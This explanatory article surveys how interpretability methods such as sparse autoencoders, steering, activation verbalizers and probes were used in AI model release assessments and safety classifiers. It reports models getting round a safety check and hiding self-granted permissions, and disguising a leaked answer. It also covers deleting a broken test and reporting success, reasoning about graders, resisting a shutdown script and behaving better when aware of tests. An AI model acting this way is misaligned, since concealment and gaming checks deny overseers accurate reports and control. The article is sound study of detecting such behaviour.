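On the synthetic honeypots, the feature for fake or suspicious content increased more than any other. The team measured activations there only while the model was reading the prompt, so the increase could not have come from the model's own written remarks about being tested. All four features were among the ten that increased most on the blackmail set. Hardly anything changed on random training documents, and the increases on ordinary chat questions were mostly in features for conversation layout.

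The researchers chose the four features from the rankings because they seemed relevant, and wrote the labels by hand. The four fill only 10 of the 40 places in the top tens for the honeypot sets. Other places went to features for the colons in data files, C# code and sexual roleplay. Choosing features this way is reasonable for an exploratory search, but someone with a different worry might have picked different ones.

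Some features became less active on the honeypots, including one that responded to mystical and often harmful AI characters and another that responded to jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. Anthropic took the drop in activity as a sign that the model really had improved. None of the features that stood out concerned deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warned that its search could have missed some.

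A second form of model diffing used only the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified logit = final + α · (final − earlier)

If "test" has a logit of 2 in the final model and 0.5 in an earlier one, its amplified logit with α = 1 is 3.5. The combination therefore exaggerates whatever training has changed. When the team compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 in this way, the amplified model pointed out the honeypots more often and earlier in its replies. In one case, it objected to a scenario that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had accepted without comment. Apparently the ordinary model already had some tendency to object.

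### Suppressing the features

The comparison showed that the features had grown, but not that they affected the model's behaviour. To test whether they did, the researchers used steering vectors to push the activations away from evaluation awareness at every token.

They tried 14 vectors. Four were the directions of the features above, and six came from other SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four were differences in activations between pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Another contrasted an AI undergoing a simulated test with one having a conversation with a user.

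The team adjusted the strength of the steering by trial and error to get the largest effect without much damage to the text, and excluded garbled responses. These were the results on three honeypot sets:

| Test | Mentions a test (no steering) | Misaligned actions (no steering) | Misaligned actions (with steering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
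| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 synthetic honeypots, every steering vector reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Only some vectors led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1–5%, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering on the same prompts. The research sabotage test had 50 prompts, so a rate of a few per cent means one or a few cases. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on that test was over 40%.

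In one later account of the audit, misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Both rates were measured on the synthetic honeypots, so they don't estimate how often the model misbehaves in general use. The 8% is the result for the most effective vector, not a typical one.

As a control, the team steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. These reduced mentions of testing by less and never led to a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the result doesn't come from just any disturbance of the model. The evidence is stronger for the SAE vectors than for the prompt-pair vectors, because the team matched the random features to the SAE vectors in size, while the prompt-pair vectors varied in size.

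In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been giving a company's private techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming and that a maintenance window will let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to do this and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. So a model may be influenced by recognising a test even when it doesn't mention one.

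The steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves. Anthropic suggested that the steering may have pushed the model into taking whatever action the situation offered without thinking about ethics, or may have made its reasoning worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Suppressing the vectors increased its misaligned actions more than it did the final model's, sometimes to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the synthetic honeypots. The final model had therefore improved in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

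### Longer conversations

The team also steered the model during 50 of the automated auditor's longer, multi-turn scenarios. For these it used weaker steering, an earlier version of the auditor and no filter for realism. Several vectors increased the behaviour that the auditor flagged as misaligned. Suppressing either the fictional-versus-real vector or the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour at once, by clearly more than random features did. The model did not behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of these experiments.

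In one scenario, the model had a competitive task that it could do better by using private user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data out and explained why. With the fake-content feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was knowingly violating the policy. In another, the model ran a mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning villages downstream. It normally called this a test, but when steered it treated the harm to public health as an acceptable trade-off. Most of the bad behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario, rather than pursuing goals of its own.

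Steering can produce effects that never occur naturally, so the team also checked whether the four features predicted the model's behavior without steering. They used the earlier version of the model, because the final one almost always mentioned the test, and sampled ten responses to each of the 100 synthetic honeypots. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly, so they accounted for only a small part of the difference between good and bad behavior.

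### How much the rates can show

The 8–9% figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real. It could be too low because the steering may have removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. The team suppressed one direction at a time, but suspected that the model represents this awareness along many dimensions. Different vectors had very different effects, as one would expect if each captured only part of it.

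It could be too high because steering has side effects. A vector might combine the model's representations of being tested and of right and wrong, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent ethics. But the feature for fake or suspicious content promotes the word "fraud", and suppressing it might make a model less likely to detect real fraud as well as staged fraud. The random features can't rule this out. Two results give some reassurance. The fictional-versus-real vector has no obvious connection to wrongdoing but had similar effects in the longer conversations, and in the case of the user data, the steered model clearly recognised that it was breaking the rules.

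The audit also did not show how awareness of a test changes the model's behavior. The researchers had found features and shown that suppressing them affected that behavior, but had not traced a path from those features to a refusal. Anthropic left that question to future research, possibly with methods for finding circuits.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of Claude Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspected that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if so, tests could make the model look safer than it would be in use. Anthropic said the finding showed an urgent need for more realistic test scenarios, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing.

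Nothing in the card suggests that these findings changed the release, and Anthropic doesn't report delaying or retraining the model because of what it found in the activations. The findings did affect how much trust to place in the tests. Without the white-box work, Anthropic could only have suspected that the model scored zero on the synthetic honeypots partly because it recognised the test. The work gave the company a rough idea of how much the score depended on that recognition, and a reason to think that the model was still no worse than its predecessors.

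The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, was less confident than Anthropic that the problem was under control. He agreed that the model was probably better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4, partly because it had also improved in situations that it couldn't have told apart from real use, but he suggested replacing some simulated users with real people's requests. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who said he now put a mental asterisk beside every alignment score because the model might have realised it was being tested.

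Anthropic accepted that even if white-box methods gave it a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests, they would not show how the model behaves in the real world. To learn that, Anthropic wrote, it would need to watch the model act normally in fully realistic versions of the highest-stakes situations in which people will use it.

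## What has interpretability added to release assessments since then?

After the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic made white-box work a regular part of its system cards. Anthropic has mostly used the results to explain odd behaviour and judge how far to trust its other tests, but they have also contributed to changes in training. In the cards it published between November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic did not attribute a delayed or cancelled release to anything it found inside a model.

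The table covers five of those cards. Its last column gives the furthest practical use that the findings reached.

| Model | White-box methods | Question | Finding | Furthest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | SAE features, steering | Why did the model hide search results from a user? | It took them for an attack, but also represented its silence as concealment | Changed how a test was read |
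| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Attribution graphs, activation oracles, SAE features, steering | Why did it misreport a tool's output? | It had already worked out a different answer | Changed how a test was read |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SAE features, activation verbalizer, steering | Did it register that it was breaking rules? | Often, and sometimes without writing so | Changed training |
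| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Automated investigator, probes, steering, natural language autoencoder | Did it think about graders without saying so? | In about 5% of sampled training episodes, on a preliminary measure | Changed how tests were read |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Measurements of internal representations | Could it tell tests from real use? | Largely yes | Changed how tests were read |

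### Less practice with staged temptations

The Sonnet 4.5 audit found that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of making the model more likely to recognise them. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, the new model never trained on anything resembling a honeypot. Anthropic did not add data to discourage the model from noticing tests or mentioning them. Penalising such remarks might only have taught the model not to mention the tests it noticed.

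White-box findings contributed to a change in training in this case, but so did Sonnet 4.5's explicit remarks about being tested, which could have been reason enough on their own.

The change only partly worked. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 and found that, when answering without written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With written reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But the rate rose again as training continued, and in the final model it was about the same as in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspected that the rise came from training the model to think harder about why a user might be asking something.

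Anthropic also repeated the steering experiments. Suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. Misaligned actions didn't change on two of the three honeypot sets and rose slightly on the third, which was about blackmail. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness influenced behaviour noticeably less than in Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't measure the difference directly, because the vectors and tests were different. The honeypots still provoked so much suspicion that Anthropic stopped using them as its main evidence about how the model behaves when it acts on its own.

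### News that the model kept to itself

In one test of an early version of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave the model a search tool and fed it invented news stories in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team during a crisis. The model told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress and didn't mention the stories.

That could look like a model lying to protect its maker. Anthropic examined the conversation with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injection (planting text in a document or search result to manipulate a model) was active on the stories. Just before the reply, a feature for ignoring prompt injections became active. The model had apparently treated the stories as planted text and ignored them, as it was trained to do. But features for "holding back one's true thoughts" and for fake explanations were also active.

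Anthropic then looked for these features in a sample of training transcripts and found the same combination in some of them. In one, the model had silently ignored a planted instruction to write everything in capitals. Ignoring such instructions is often right, but Anthropic worried that the model seemed to represent this as hiding something from the user. Anthropic called for more research into how it trains models to resist such instructions.

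This evidence is correlational, since Anthropic reported which features were active but not what happened when it suppressed them. Another result from the same card suggests caution about labels, because a feature for fraud and deception also fired when the model played a part in a harmless role-play exercise for call-centre staff. The model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive.

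### Turning activations into text

With an SAE, researchers have to look up what each active feature means. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added an activation oracle, a language model further trained to take another model's activation as input and explain in words what that activation represents. Karvonen and colleagues had trained oracles to answer researchers' questions. Anthropic's version, built from an early copy of Opus 4.6, instead describes the activation at a single token in 256 tokens of free text.

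For example, the researchers gave the oracle the activation at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It described a children's rhyme whose next line was probably about a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had used an attribution graph, which takes far more work, to reach a similar conclusion about an older model.

Anthropic later renamed the tool an activation verbalizer, and by May 2026 it was describing the verbalizer as part of a natural language autoencoder. The other part is a reconstructor, which sees only the verbalizer's text and tries to recover the activation:

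text = V(h)

ĥ = R(text)

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The two parts train together to bring ĥ close to h. As with an SAE, nobody has to supply correct descriptions in advance, but a verbalizer has no fixed dictionary and can write any text.

This freedom also lets the verbalizer make things up. Its text must carry information about the activation for the reconstruction to be good, but it does not have to be true in every detail. If a doctor is asking about a dose and the verbalizer writes that a nurse is asking, the reconstructor may still come close to the original activation. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can invent details of the context, and it treats a concept as solid evidence only when the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. Even an accurate description covers only what an activation represents, not how the model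 computed it or how the model will use it.

### A right answer with a false source

The most detailed diagnosis in the Opus 4.6 card began with an automated audit. The model called a tool to solve a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the auditor had set the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. It did similar things in other tests when a tool returned a surprising result.

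The first white-box check made this look worse. It turned up features for bugs and deception, so the researchers considered whether the model was trying to mislead the user. They then built an attribution graph for the moment when the model wrote the number, and found two mechanisms pulling in different directions:

- One attended to the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. It made "492" more likely.
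- The other attended back to the user's question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool.

The second mechanism outweighed the first, which can happen without any decision to deceive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first adds 3 to the logit of "492" and the second adds 5 to the logit of "491". If the two logits were otherwise equal, "491" would be about seven times as likely as "492" (e² ≈ 7.4). The graph did show the two mechanisms competing.

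The deception features had a different explanation. They were active after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle's description of the next token mentioned a subtly wrong answer and a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's voice, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model first mixed up two sources and then recognised its false report as misleading, though it did not correct itself.

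Without the graph, the features could easily have led to the wrong conclusion, because they showed that the model represented deception but not whether that representation had caused the answer. However, Anthropic did not report suppressing either mechanism to see whether the answer changed. It had no evidence that the behaviour spread to other kinds of deception, though it considered such spread a theoretical concern.

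The same tools helped explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes got stuck between two answers during training. In one geometry problem, it kept calculating 24 but writing 48, and at one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it. The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong number. An attribution graph traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The activation oracle described the problem as a classic whose standard answer was 48. Both results fit the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its own calculation.

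Researchers also investigated early versions of the model that replied in the wrong language. One replied in Russian to an English message from someone who was drinking vodka in the middle of the night. A feature for Russia became active within the first few words, and the oracle described the text as broken English, probably translated from Russian. In four other conversations, the researchers found that the model had represented Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish long before it wrote in that language. So the model had guessed the user's native language and replied in it.

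### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and early versions sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task. To find out whether the model registered that it was overstepping, Anthropic examined conversations in which employees had used the model for programming.

In one case, an automated safety check stopped the model from putting a risky setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, but then planned to get around it by leaving the setting out and adding a note telling the user where to insert it. As it wrote the note, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. The text mentioned none of these, so someone reading only the model's words would have missed the signal.

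The verbalizer's output was milder. It described the task as legitimate and requiring this setting, and described leaving the choice to the user as the right decision. Anthropic thought the two results were compatible, because a model can represent that it is bypassing a check without representing this as wrong. The check also caught the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script.

Two rarer cases looked more serious. In the first, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and arranged for the change to delete itself afterwards. It left a comment giving a plausible reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation and for concealed actions were active at the time, and the verbalizer described the deletion as "cleanup to avoid detection".

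In the second case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests this was a mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number but deliberately widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Here its written reasoning also revealed this, because it discussed how tight the margin could plausibly be.

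Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version. For these episodes, it reported which features were active but did not test their effects. Another experiment shows that knowing a feature is active may not be enough to tell what it does. In a different conversation, the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When researchers suppressed this feature, the model didn't consider the search and worked on the task in ordinary ways. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it refused and called the task unsafe.

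An active feature for wrongdoing does not always push a model towards wrongdoing. Anthropic suggested that such features represent both the idea of the act and the fact that it is bad. The idea may have more influence at low strength, and the disapproval may have more at high strength. In some settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common, while stronger steering made it rarer.

Surprisingly, steering an earlier version of the model with vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed led it to think less before acting and to take more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Anthropic guessed that positive emotions push the model to act, while negative ones make it stop and think.

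### Catching problems during training

Most of these investigations began with behaviour someone had already noticed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used features to decide which training transcripts to read, on a larger scale than before. It chose features for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the subject. People read the groups that looked most worrying.

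In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files. A bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but training would have rewarded the model for something it represented as wrong. Anthropic worried that this could teach it to ignore restrictions in other situations.

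Anthropic says it "sometimes mitigated" training problems that this monitoring revealed, but did not say which ones. Interpretability affected training more directly here than it did for Opus 4.5, because the features led researchers to the problem. Anthropic never rewarded or punished the model for its feature activations. Doing so could have trained the model to avoid setting off the detector while still misbehaving.

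White-box methods were less helpful in explaining where the reckless behaviour came from. The researchers compared the model before and after post-training and found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had fallen modestly. They could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, and sometimes turned up examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

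For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave some of this work to an automated investigator, a Claude model that could look up the active features at each token of a worrying transcript and check them against the written reasoning. It mostly found cases of knowing dishonesty. In one, the model being assessed described an image the user had forgotten to attach. The model never mentioned in its reasoning that the image was missing, but a feature for missing attachments was active. In another, the model abandoned a correct claim because the user objected, while a "not legitimate" feature was active.

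### Thoughts about the grader

Training tasks usually have a grader, often a program that checks the answer. A model that thinks about the grader may learn to satisfy the check instead of the user. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model used macros (small scripts that automate steps) despite instructions not to, then added a line at the top of its script declaring that it had not used them. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but Anthropic's verbalizer described the line as a signal to potential checkers and possibly a way to avoid detection.

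In another case, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. Using the SAE, Anthropic found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because it had mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for graders. But the model had read in the task's instructions where most of its reward would come from, so the verbalizer's mentions of grading might partly have reflected those instructions. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts affected what the model did in either case.

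By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic could estimate how common this was. It picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had the verbalizer describe the activations. A Claude model then judged whether each description involved a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions involved a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. The model seemed to be exploiting the grader in 0.5% of episodes, a figure that includes episodes where the prompt had brought up grading.

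Anthropic said it did not trust the method to give precise rates, and small errors could change them substantially. If the verbalizer and the judge together raised a false alarm on 0.1% of tokens, a sample of 50 tokens would contain at least one false alarm in about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), which could account for the whole result. But if a model thought about the grader on 1% of its tokens, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the verbalizer was not simply inventing these thoughts. It published the result as a sign that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to monitor the model.

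### Telling tests from real use

Every one of these cards returns to evaluation awareness, the problem that the Sonnet 4.5 audit raised. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for signs that the model recognised its automated audits. It first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. In the rest, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were unclear, and 7.6% showed some, usually without the model saying so. The verbalizer found evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions at Anthropic.

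So the tool did not describe everything as a test. But the comparison is uneven, because everyday programming rarely involves the high stakes of an audit scenario, and a real high-stakes situation might also make the model suspicious. Anthropic also tried a probe for evaluation awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used probes to compare audits with real programming sessions. The audit scenarios based on real sessions scored as the most natural, but only about 30% of them scored at or below the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probes could not tell the two apart. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far.

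The Sonnet 4.5 audit had left open how far steering reduces a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed a test-awareness vector in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but the activation oracle still detected signs of awareness in a fairly large share of the transcripts.

The effect of steering has also varied between models. It mainly made Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more willing to help people do harm. Anthropic pointed out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how a model detects misuse, in which case it would also happen with real requests. In Opus 4.8, steering also increased deception and important omissions. Often a concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. However, the steering made the text worse, and most of the unrelated control vectors moved the scores in the same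 direction, but by less.

### Risk reports and release decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing assessments of the risk from all its models together. The first, the *Risk Report* (2026), considers whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. It argues that the model probably has no dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and that it could not have hidden such goals from the assessment.

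Interpretability is one of seven kinds of evidence for the second claim. Others include the model's unreliability on complex tasks and its low success rate at secret side tasks when a monitor was watching. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that this would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many situations, but did not think it likely to have caught goals that appear only in situations the researchers hadn't studied. For most of the tests that its conclusions depended on, Anthropic also ran versions with and without steering against evaluation awareness.

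Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. It rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. Interpretability made that conclusion somewhat more credible, but the argument did not depend on it.

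The reasons Anthropic gave for its release decisions did not come from interpretability. It chose the safeguards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 based on their capabilities in areas such as biology and automating AI research. It said the increases in misaligned behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6 did not affect its decision to deploy the model. Of the five models, it withheld only Mythos Preview from general release, offering it to selected partners for defensive work. The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the evidence for that skill came from observing what the model could do.

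Nearly all the white-box evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and the tools, picked the episodes and decided what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute independently checked how often Opus 4.5 talked about being tested, but it measured behaviour, not activations. Outsiders can't repeat the internal experiments without access to the models. They also can't judge how much the monitoring of Mythos Preview mattered, because Anthropic has not said which problems it fixed or whether its other checks would have found them.

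## Did the practical uses come from circuits research or from simpler methods?

The interpretability tools that companies run on real users' requests are mostly probes, which need labelled examples but no knowledge of the model's circuits. Kramár and colleagues, who built the probes for Gemini, credit the basic technique to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, which appeared four years before the first Circuits essay.

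### What each use required

The table sorts the main known uses by the minimum that researchers needed for each. The least demanding requirement is a labelled contrast, meaning two sets of examples that differ in one property. The most demanding is a circuit, because tracing one in a large model usually also requires a learned dictionary of features.

| Use | Model | Least it required |
|---|---|---|
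| Explaining a misreported tool output | Claude Opus 4.6 | A circuit |
| Explaining why a model kept writing 48 for 24 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A circuit |
| Finding what had changed during training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A dictionary |
| Choosing which training transcripts to read | Claude Mythos Preview | A dictionary |
| Estimating how often a model thinks about its grader | Claude Opus 4.8 | An activation verbalizer |
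| Suppressing awareness of a test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A labelled contrast |
| Comparing audits with real programming sessions | Claude Opus 4.8 | A labelled contrast |
| Flagging requests for help with cyberattacks | Gemini | A labelled contrast |
| Flagging requests for help with weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A labelled contrast |

Both circuits explained odd behaviour that someone had already noticed. Dictionaries were more useful because their features led researchers to problems in training, some of which Anthropic fixed. Only methods based on labelled contrasts have been used on live traffic.

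Researchers often used more than the simplest methods. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, most of Anthropic's steering vectors came from a dictionary and only a few from pairs of prompts. But in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) credits the prompt pairs. He says that subtracting the difference from a single pair worked, and that the field's long effort at near-complete reverse engineering had been basically useless for this purpose.

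Nanda is right that the steering didn't require a dictionary, but his point slightly undervalues what the dictionary added. It identified what had changed during training without anyone naming the concept first. Even so, the team had a strong hint, because the model's responses to its testers repeatedly mentioned that it was being tested.

### Google DeepMind tries the simple thing first

Neel Nanda helped develop Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers and now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He had once given interpretability a low chance of enormous success, but now gave it a high chance of moderate success.

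His team announced a new approach, pragmatic interpretability, in late November 2025. The researchers start with a goal that matters for safety, such as getting a model to believe it is not being tested. They then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and find an objective task that shows whether they have learned anything true and useful.

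Nanda traces the change partly to sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the researchers tried to make the reconstructions more accurate, and he doesn't think he learned much from this. They learned more once they asked what they could do with the technique.

The team also has a rule that researchers should try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes before anything elaborate, and should build something new only when these fail.

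One of the team's own investigations shows how far simpler methods can go. The researchers gave Gemini some maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths or had mistaken the script for the real puzzle. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. They ended the project there, which Nanda called "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

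Reading the reasoning worked in this example because the model wrote its reasons down, which the model in the Sonnet 4.5 audit sometimes didn't do. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the instruction was clear, so confusion may not explain every case.

Some researchers have a broader objection to the new approach. Important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone knows what they will be useful for, and a two-week check might have stopped the research behind them. The DeepMind team accepts that this could be true, and its members disagree about how much basic research the field should do. But the team thinks the field already has more of this work than it needs, because researchers enjoy doing it.

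Another objection is that keeping only the methods that beat simpler alternatives on a measured task would eliminate those that reveal how a model works but score worse. The team answers that prediction can itself be a proxy task, because anyone who claims to understand a mechanism can predict what the model will do next and check. That seems right for claims about mechanisms, though the choice of task still matters a great deal. In the team's own example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and fail on real deception.

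It would be odd to count all this as a success for circuits research, because the team says its approach is not mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense. The team also says it doesn't much mind what people call the approach.

### Probes on real traffic

Nanda is also an author of the Gemini paper. Its main measure is a weighted error rate, in which wrongly flagging an ordinary request counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a monitor, had an error rate of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the team's chosen probe, 3.71% for the smaller model Flash Lite, and 6.18% for a plain linear probe.

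So the simplest probe was not good enough. It missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs, where the chosen probe missed 3%, and it missed far more of the jailbreaks and of the attacks spread over several turns. The simplest probe does badly on long inputs because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a score above 0 counts as harmful, and an input has ten tokens in a row that score 3 and 990 others that score −1. The average is −0.96, so the probe does not flag the input. The chosen probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest, which here is 3.

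Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long harmless inputs, because a long input offers many chances for one. One version that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. The team also got good results (2.38%) by training an older design directly on long inputs, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Combining a probe with Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

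This took a lot of engineering, but nobody had to know which features the probe was reading.

Anthropic followed a similar path. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. Their better linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and needed almost no extra computation. Using such a probe as a first filter reduced the whole system's computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had not yet tested the probe against people attacking it directly, and warned that it might do worse.

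They built a production version next. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads every layer of the model while it writes its reply. One difficulty was that each training example carried a single label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange can open harmlessly. The team therefore weighted the positions in the text unequally during training:

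w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and w(t) is how much an error there counts. If a harmful exchange has two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a later passage that scores 2, their weights are about 0.007 and 0.993. Treating the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule penalizes a confident false alarm heavily.

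A probe takes very little compute to run. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimated that a probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model trained as a classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, which normally means scoring real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a language model on every exchange. Anthropic's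 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

This didn't make the system less accurate. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious weakness, a lower rate per attempt than for any earlier design in the paper. The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes, so the activations evidently held some information that the text classifier missed. On its own, though, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

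The production probe learned from labelled exchanges, and neither its design nor its training required a dictionary or a circuit. Anthropic says the technique "builds on our interpretability research", which may well be true of the company's general habit of looking at activations.

### OpenAI's route back

OpenAI, where the circuits method began, has published research on model internals since 2023 but has produced fewer practical results. Its researchers used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, then in 2024 trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

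A year later they used the same kind of tool to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. As in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they used the dictionary to suggest what had changed, by comparing features before and after the training. One feature, which they associated with a toxic persona, had a large effect. Adding it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also reversed the misalignment.

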